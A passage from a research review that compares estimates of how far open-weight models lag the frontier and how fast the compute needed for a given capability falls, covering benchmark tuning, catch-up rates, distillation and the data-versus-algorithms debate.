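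| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyber | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 in 2025) |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
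| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Sept 2026 | Open-weight models | IKEA assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 (64 days) |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3.1 (93 days) |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 5.8 (177 days) |

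Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to nearly 7, so a good part of the variation doesn't come from the choice of follower. The estimate of nearly 7 months comes from AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, the same model was only four months behind.

Epoch found that Chinese models were never less than four months behind, yet open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three months behind on average. The two figures cover different periods, which explains some of the discrepancy, since the WeirdML team found that before July 2024 Chinese open models lagged notably further behind than open models in general. The treatment of jumps probably explains some more of it.

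Jumps also make it harder to convert points to months. Epoch equates the four-month lag of 2026 with a gap of 8 ECI points, but a frontier that gains 14 points a year needs almost seven months to gain 8. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the first model to pass a follower's level usually passes it by several points. The lag in months is measured from that model's release date, while the gap in points includes those extra points.

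The sources also disagree on whether followers are getting closer. The WeirdML team found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, whereas AISI saw it shrink in cyber. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single set of benchmarks can't answer the question, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that in each period open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. The lag could still be growing, because matching the first model of a period is easier than keeping up with its successors, which the leaders now release faster.

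### Do equal scores mean equal ability?

These lag estimates all rely on the assumption that a follower with the leader's old score has the leader's old abilities. A developer can raise a model's score more than its abilities by training on problems that resemble a popular test, or by failing to remove the test's questions from the training data. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for, and the WeirdML team found a lag almost twice as long on them as on public ones.

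Besides tuning, two other effects could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. People who run these tests often keep the questions secret by avoiding Chinese companies' own services and using other hosts, whose copies of the model may work slightly worse. Some leaders have also had an advantage on tests that count as private. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. But developers tend to train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain even when they have never seen the questions, and the team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still, though it says this is speculation. Epoch AI likewise warns that open-weight developers seem to tune more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates their distance from the frontier.

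CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 allow a closer look. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The near-parity in mathematics means little because every model scores close to full marks, so software results are more informative. In PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and never published, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed significantly below Opus 4.6 on this test, although Z.ai had described its coding ability as roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

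Whether that proves tuning depends on which models are compared. Percentages near the top of a scale compress differences, so odds, the ratio of successes to failures, give a fairer comparison. Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both the public and private software tests, which is no sign of tuning. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. Either the Z.ai and Anthropic models both do better on the public test than their general coding ability warrants, or GPT-5.5 is unusually good at translating programs.

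Kimi K3 is clearly behind in mathematics. It scored about 39% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. scaling01 noted that it was behind even GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot's announcement had covered 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent work and none tested serious mathematics, long documents or hacking. Nothing in the list was false, but readers could not have learned about the gap in mathematics from it.

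Kimi K3 also lags behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control, the most severe outcome, in an average of 20 tasks, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

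In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its index with version 5, which has two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones and, for the first time, is based mostly on private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), Qi (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version but was twelfth on the new one by early December, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks the new tests exposed weaknesses in long, difficult work that the old ones had missed.

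That is plausible, but the fall in rank exaggerates the point. Fable 5.2 and other new American models had joined the table since October. A follower's rank depends on how many models are above it, so three leaders that each release several models in a season can push it down many places without getting much further ahead in time. On the same company's Progress Index that week, K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

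A separate test supports Qi's reading. Surge AI's "sudo L7" gives coding agents 60 tasks that call for judgment, such as choosing an architecture or noticing that technically correct code is the wrong thing to ship. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, while Fable 5.1, which equals it on the Progress Index, scored 32.2%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so low scores on this test are not limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

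### Fields where followers match the leaders

Followers have matched or beaten the leaders in some areas, and not only on public tests. K3 ranked first in Arena's front-end coding comparison, where people choose between web pages built by two models, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. scaling01 also rates K3 as equal to Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

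The best evidence against the tuning explanation is K3's result on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test made up of long office projects with thousands of input files. K3 scored 1,543, behind only Fable 5 at 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The new index gives this test 15% of its weight (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), so private data alone can't explain the low ranking of K3's successor. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, and an index of scores doesn't include such differences.

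In a similar case from security, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten systems with unpublished flaws that his team had found, including one at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which is about two months older, but lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but a model either breaks in or doesn't, and memorising a public benchmark wouldn't have helped.

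So the tuning explanation holds on average but not in every case. A follower can really be two months behind at finding security flaws or building web pages and much further behind in research mathematics, and an index combines the two lags.

### Unreleased models and removed abilities

Every lag in the table is measured from public releases. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although it may not have been the same version. Measuring from that date would lengthen the forward-looking lag from 9–11 months to 10–12 months. Followers also delay releasing their models, but probably for less time; scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing in American laboratories adds about a month.

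Governments can also delay a release. In 2026 the United States temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Fortune. When only the leader's release is delayed, the measured lag shrinks even if the capability gap between the laboratories is unchanged. scaling01 suspects that this explains much of K3's apparent success.

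Measurements can instead overstate a developer's lag when it removes an ability on purpose, for instance by leaving material on cyberattacks out of a model's training. A cyber lag based on the released model would still be useful for estimating what people can do with the weights as published, but not for judging what the developer could build if it chose to.

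## How fast does the compute needed for a known capability fall?

Another way to measure catching up is the catch-up rate, the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a known capability falls each year. If a capability first took 10^25 FLOP, a developer two years later needs 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at a catch-up rate of 3. At a rate of 60, the developer needs 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about what Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2.

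The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6. The estimate of 60, also published, is based on newer models and a simpler method.

### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured the fall directly. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.) The method starts from a fixed score on a capability index. Scher found the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A straight line through the logarithm of their compute gives the rate:

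log10 C(t) = a − s·t

Here C is compute, t is time in years, and a is the starting point. The slope s is in powers of ten per year, so the catch-up rate is 10^s. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. Scher repeated the fit at every fifth point.

| Score to reach | Catch-up rate per year | Models on the line | Period |
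|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 |
| 15 | 11 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 |
| 25 | 210 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 |
| 30 | 17 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 |
| 35 | 26 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 |
| 40 | 16 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 |
| 55 | 11 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 |
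| 60 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 |

The median rate is 16, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the levels that seemed more trustworthy. That average is 1.76 powers of ten, or a rate of 57, which the title rounds to 60. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

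The most extreme rates come from very little data. At a score of 45, the line falls about 300-fold in less than seven months, and extrapolating that to a full year gives the rate of 30,000. At a score of 50, there are only two models, released five weeks apart, and the second used about 7% less compute. Scher gave no weight to the levels from 50 up. At a score of 10, the line has three models, and leaving one out can make the rate as low as 1.2 or as high as ten million, depending on which one.

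The twelve lines also share models, so they are not twelve separate measurements. The five lines from 30 to 50 all end with a model released on 10 September 2025, probably the same one. The four lowest lines all start with GPT-4, because the dataset has no usable weaker model released before it. GPT-4 scored 21.5, far more than a level of 5 requires, which makes the starting compute at that level look too high.

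The weighted mean depends heavily on the single line at 45. Without that line it drops from 57 to about 25, while the median stays at 16. The median is therefore the better summary of these data, although it can move too when the set of models changes:

| Models included | Median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or likely compute estimates (main result) | 16 | 57 |
| Confident estimates only | 13 | 47 |
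| All estimates | 70 | 55 |
| Main result without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 16 | 44 |

The median jumps to 70 because of the highest capability levels. When the least certain compute estimates are included, xAI's Grok 4 becomes the starting point at those levels, and the rates there range from over 100 million to more than 10^16. These rates raise the median, which counts every level equally, but they have no weight in the mean.

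### A check on two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its successor Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later and scored higher with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold saving. At the weighted mean rate of 57-fold per year, a saving that large should take 7.1 months, close to the actual gap. At the median rate of 16-fold per year, it should take more than ten months.

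Scher chose the two models partly because they were close to the efficiency record when they came out, so the check is weaker than it looks. The newer model, unlike the older one, also reasons at length before answering. It took about 60 million output tokens to run the whole index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At typical prices, that is about $38 compared with $3.40, so the cost of running the test rose about elevenfold, roughly the same factor by which training compute fell.

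Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, though, because Scher also found that the base models were very close in ability before either had learned to reason or follow instructions. So most of the elevenfold reduction in compute for this pair seems to be real, at least on the benchmarks in that comparison.

### When the first model wasted compute

The sharpest criticism in the discussion of Scher's post came from a commenter who argued that the result depended largely on two starting points, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models that followed look more efficient by comparison.

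Grok 3 illustrates the problem. On 17 February 2025 it became the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45, with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The difference arose because the two laboratories were using methods of different quality at the same time, but a line through the two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10^52 a year. Ho and colleagues warn of a similar pair, Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which would naively imply a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

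Scher reran the analysis without the two suspect models. The median didn't change, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. The rates at 30, 35 and 40, where neither model is on the line, were already between 16 and 26. At 45, the rate was still about 3,000 without Grok 3. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong but still thought the drop in the weighted mean was large for removing two models.

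The other end of the 25 line also matters. The line starts with Llama, at 405 billion parameters, and includes EXAONE 4.0, a South Korean model with 1.2 billion. The critic had overlooked EXAONE 4.0 and couldn't explain its score.

The critic also suggested reporting two catch-up rates, one for followers of inefficiently trained models like Grok and Llama and one for followers of GPT, Claude and Gemini. This is a good idea in principle. If a leading model used ten times more compute than it needed, a follower can save that factor of ten only once, so it shouldn't count towards a rate that compounds every year. But splitting the data would leave even fewer models on each trend line, and the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini rarely publish their training compute.

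That secrecy also keeps some models out of the data. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, but Scher left it out for lack of a good estimate of its compute. Including it could have made the line at 45 much less steep. The critic expected that missing proprietary models would usually lower the estimated rate, so the overall direction of this error is unclear.

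Errors in the compute estimates are more likely to raise the estimated rate than lower it. The method looks for the model with the least compute at each capability level, so it tends to select models with underestimated compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200, largely because of wrong estimates for two small models, which Scher then corrected. An overestimate raises the rate only if it is for the first model at a level.

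### Are the scores comparable?

Scher accepted two further objections as important limitations. Tuning models to benchmarks and leaked test questions have probably become more common, so a later model may reach an old score with less real ability than the earlier model had.

Ho and colleagues found some evidence on the size of the tuning effect by comparing benchmarks that large developers report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored higher on the reported ones by the equivalent of roughly two to three months of frontier progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That bias is small compared with a rate of 16, though it is an average over many models, and those that use the least compute may be the most heavily tuned.

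Reasoning makes a larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the index with reasoning on and 41 with it off, so a model can gain about nine points without further pre-training by using more compute on each answer. Scher used every model's highest reasoning setting but counted mostly pre-training compute, judging that later training probably added less than 10% for most models. Some of the measured saving therefore comes from shifting compute from training a model to running it.

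Scher and the critic disagreed about whether that shift should count. Scher argued that it should, because reasoning is a better method, as was the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and a measure of progress should include better methods. Scher also said that running cost hardly matters for dangerous uses, since one study put the cost of a successful software exploit at about $24. The critic replied that training compute is no longer a good stand-in for total cost, so for ordinary economic work, a model that is cheap to train but expensive to run may not be cheap overall.

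Both are right for their own purposes. A government worried about who could train a dangerous model needs the training figure, while a company deciding whether to replace a larger model needs the two costs together.

### Two other estimates

Ho and colleagues tried the direct method in an appendix of their paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability, each about as wide as half a year of frontier progress, and fitted a line in every band with at least three models that set efficiency records. This gave ten rates, ranging from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. They called the method "quite unreliable" and used it to check their main estimate, which rests on a statistical model. Scher objected that the main estimate was no more reliable, because one of its key numbers came from only twelve Llama models.

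The two studies disagree most where they overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22 on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, which puts it inside both bands with a rate of 2. On the Artificial Analysis index, it is in the level with a rate of 30,000. The rate for any single level is therefore very unreliable, but the studies' medians, 10 and 16, are close for such noisy data.

Prices give a different kind of evidence, because they are public and training compute often isn't. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run a benchmark on each model from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price fell for a given score:

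log(price) = β0 + β1 · logit(score) + β2 · t

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price. The estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Part of that fall came from cheaper chips rather than better models, and competition may also have cut the profit margins of companies with closed models. To account for both, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell close to cost, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3. The rate also varied with the GPQA Diamond score, from 1.7 in the lowest band to 31 in the highest.

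Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that running cost grows in proportion to a model's parameter count, while training compute grows with the square of that count because bigger models also train on more text. By that rule, a threefold fall in running cost implies a ninefold fall in training compute, which would put the price-based estimate close to Ho and colleagues' figure of 10. The conversion is rough, because reasoning models write more tokens per answer and developers often train small models on more text than the rule assumes, but it removes much of the apparent conflict between the two estimates.

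Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) reviewed most of this evidence. Ho distrusts trend lines fitted to a few models but thinks it unlikely that several methods would all find rapid progress by coincidence. Ho's best guess is also about 10.

| Estimate | Quantity that falls | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, median | Training compute | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
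| MIRI, weighted mean | Training compute | 57 | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Training compute | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Training compute | 10 | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | Training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 | 1.7 to 31 across GPQA bands |
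| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | Computing needed to run it | About 3 | |

A catch-up rate of 10 to 20 fits these results best for 2023 to 2025, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A rate of 3 looks too low for training compute once reasoning and distillation are included, and 60 depends too much on one line.

The uncertainty matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, points out that a legal threshold set in training compute has to come down as training gets more efficient, or dangerous models will fall below it. The paper quotes a range of 3 to 60 times a year for the efficiency gain. At 3, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and at 60 in less than 14 months. But the low figure covers pre-training up to 2023, while the high figure is an average that Scher didn't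 adopt as a personal estimate, so the two aren't measures of the same thing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also found that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

### Do distilled models belong in the measure?

A distilled model looks extremely efficient if the compute used to train its teacher isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early model distilled from Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, less than a thirtieth. But it could not have been made without BERT, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

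Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's own final training run, and a teacher model adds compute from elsewhere. Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled in a measure of catch-up, because existing models will by default help to train new ones, whether as teachers, as writers of training data or as research assistants. A follower's costs therefore already reflect that help.

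Another practical obstacle, which both sides acknowledge, is that developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. Even a record-setting model like OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When Ho and colleagues put the known distilled models back, their main estimate fell only from about 6 to about 5. That doesn't prove that distillation matters little, because the data probably already included some undisclosed distilled models.

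Scher's choice to include distilled models is right for predicting how much compute followers will need to match an existing model, as long as they have access to a strong teacher. That access isn't guaranteed, and Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. For a developer with no teacher, a rate that includes distilled models is too optimistic. It is also a poor guide to the frontier, where no rival has a stronger model for the leader to learn from.

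### A forecast that can't be scored

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher ended the analysis by predicting that a year later, a model could score 65 with as little as about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth as much. Despite their long argument over the method, their forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. The critic added that this target would overstate progress in methods.

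The date has passed, but the data don't show who was closer. The forecast used version 3.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced in January 2026. The new version dropped three of the ten tests, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and the company later stopped reporting them. By September 2026 the index was at version 4.3, with several more tests replaced, so a small model released that summer has no score on the old scale.

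Using the new scale would change the question, because a score of 65 on its first version would have required a better model than any that existed in January 2026. The best models scored 73 on the old version and 50 on the first new one, according to The Decoder. Later scores can't be reliably converted back to the old scale either, since version 5 re-scored only the newest models, as Globaia notes.

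Someone could still settle it by running the ten original tests on small open-weight models from 2026 whose training compute is known. However, the result might fit both forecasts. Scher's 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the critic's from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, so both included any fall in compute between about 4-fold and 63-fold.

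## How fast do better methods move the frontier itself?

The catch-up rate compares two existing models, one that reached a score first and one that reached it later with less compute. At the frontier, one of the two models needed for a comparison doesn't exist. A record-setting model usually uses more compute than the previous record-setter, as well as better methods and data. Separating these causes would require training a model with last year's methods and this year's compute, and nobody pays for a training run that large with methods they know are out of date.

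Researchers therefore have to estimate how that model would have done. They can express the yearly gain from better methods and data as a frontier rate, which is how many times more compute would have given the same gain. If last year's methods would have needed six times as much compute to match this year's model, the frontier rate is 6. Multiplying the compute a developer used by this efficiency gain gives what Epoch AI calls effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed.

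Laboratories can estimate this better than outsiders because they have scaling curves for their own methods, which show how performance rises with compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains the calculation with invented numbers. A laboratory trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. On the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

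### Turning points into compute

Outsiders have to use public scores and estimates of compute. Ho and colleagues start from a straight line:

C = k · log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from each step up in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Adding compute alone moves a developer along the line, while better methods raise b, which shifts the whole line up.

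Suppose methods improve from b1 to b2 in a year. To match a new model that used compute F, the old methods need a larger amount F′:

k · log F′ + b1 = k · log F + b2

log(F′ / F) = (b2 − b1) / k

With logarithms to base 10, the frontier rate F′/F is therefore 10^((b2 − b1)/k). If k is 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute and b rises by 4 points a year, the rate is 10^0.8, or about 6.3. If the developer also uses 3.2 times as much compute as before, which is half a power of ten, it gains another 2.5 points. Its score rises by 6.5 points in total and its effective compute by a factor of 20.

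An error in k affects the estimated frontier rate in two ways. Outsiders see only the 6.5 points and an estimate of the compute. If k were really 3, the extra compute would explain 1.5 points and leave 5 for better methods, and each of those 5 points would also be equivalent to more compute. The frontier rate would then be 46, compared with 2 if k were 8.

To find k, Ho and colleagues looked for families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, using natural logarithms and the paper's scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the rate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data would account for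 slightly more than half of the progress.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Frontier rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The newest family gives a rate at least four times as high as the other two. Ho and colleagues distrust it but saw no strong reason to leave it out. They therefore base their conversion rate between compute and capability for the whole industry on twelve models from one company, none of them a reasoning model.

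Other analytical choices also change the estimate. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives a rate of 2.7, but this approach overstates k because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A single regression on compute and release date gives 20. Tracking the best methods in any model, including models that set no capability record, gives 9.

The main estimate leaves out distilled models because of their teachers' compute. Including them adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and lowers the average k to 0.1625. The rate then falls from about 6 to about 5, a difference too small to mean much when the inputs are so heavily rounded.

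A simpler check is to compare models from different dates that used about the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison and others between GPT models, Epoch AI estimates a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. Ho and colleagues made the same kind of comparison at 19 levels of compute. Their results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, somewhat above their main estimate of 0.297.

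All these figures assume that better methods save the same factor of compute at every scale. An innovation that saves a factor of six at 10^21 FLOP would then also save a factor of six at 10^25, and the frontier rate and the catch-up rate would be equal. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

### When more compute looks like new ideas

A rate as high as 6 or 10 times a year seems too high. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

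Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind the 2024 estimate of about 3 times a year, which came from hundreds of language models and amounted to a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed the modern features of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The features and the switch from the LSTM, the type of network that came before the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so this method can exaggerate the joint effect of innovations. Even with generous allowances for other innovations and better data, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

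Most of the missing factor depended on scale. When the team trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives an advantage of 352 times.

The second innovation corrected a rule that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule gave too little to the text, and this mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew. The correction, from a 2022 paper known for its model Chinchilla, saved another factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. Everything else saved a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the first innovation's gives a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent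 innovations account for 88% of that total.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a hypothetical example to show why this matters for measurement. Suppose the transformer needs N times less compute than the LSTM at 2018 compute levels, and 10N times less at 2025 levels. If developers invented nothing in between and only bought more compute, the usual method would still measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or nearly 40% a year.

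The choice of baseline can determine whether we measure any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that use more compute each year but keep the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest networks in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute to reach 2023 budgets. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, twice the current figure. The estimate also covers only the period before reasoning models, which other researchers have estimated to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

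The finding weakens the 2024 estimate more than the newer estimate of 6. The 2024 study covered years in which transformers replaced LSTMs and the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. The newer estimate takes k from transformers, so a developer that trained a bigger LLaMA would move along the line without raising b, and the switch from LSTMs can't inflate the estimate. Only more recent innovations that work better at larger scale could inflate it. There may be some, and nobody has run comparable experiments on reinforcement learning.

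Davidson suggests that the distortion is also small in the laboratories' own measurements, because compute grows only a little between one measurement and the next. In his invented example, the laboratory can remove the distortion by training its 2026 methods with only the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the efficiency gain is 2.5 instead of 3.3. That difference is noticeable, but far smaller than the one between 100 and 22,000.

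### New algorithms or better data?

"Algorithmic progress" often means everything that isn't compute. Byrnes, a self-described non-expert on the subject, breaks it into five kinds.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Network design, optimisers | Probably under 10 times since 2018, about 30% a year |
| Handling long texts | Multi-head latent attention | Important, but not quantified |
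| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 3 to 20 times on a fixed setup, then a ceiling |
| Data | Experts' examples, distillation | Important, but not quantified |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Reasoning, human feedback, images, tools | None |

The 30% figure leaves out the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. It is a rough estimate that combines a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and a guessed factor of two for anything the published studies don't cover.

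This doesn't contradict a frontier rate of a factor of 6 a year, which includes data and much of the gain from reasoning. If both numbers are right, core methods contribute a factor of 1.3 a year and everything else contributes about 4.6. The main open question is whether data can supply most of that 4.6.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge thinks most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes this to more data and, above all, data closer to what people want models to do. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Leading developers also pay experts to write problems and worked answers, and build copies of websites for models to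 practise on. Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations, because the models have had much more practice at the kinds of tasks they are tested on.

Practice on test-like problems can raise scores more than it raises general ability, but a model that has practised bookkeeping is more useful to a bookkeeper. Gains from data count in full under the definition of the frontier rate, but they may be harder to extend if each new skill needs another batch of expensive examples.

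A forum user who shared Millidge's essay cited Gundlach's paper to support it, then withdrew the point after readers objected. The paper measures how well models predict text, and better data may improve test scores without improving predictions on a fixed collection of web pages. One of its co-authors replied that the results don't show that data made all the difference, only that many specific changes produced many specific improvements that are hard to count in one unit. So the paper is weak evidence on data either way. As a proper test, Millidge proposes training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 one on data from each of those years, with equal compute. This would cost far less than a frontier model, and outsiders would learn more from it than from another regression.

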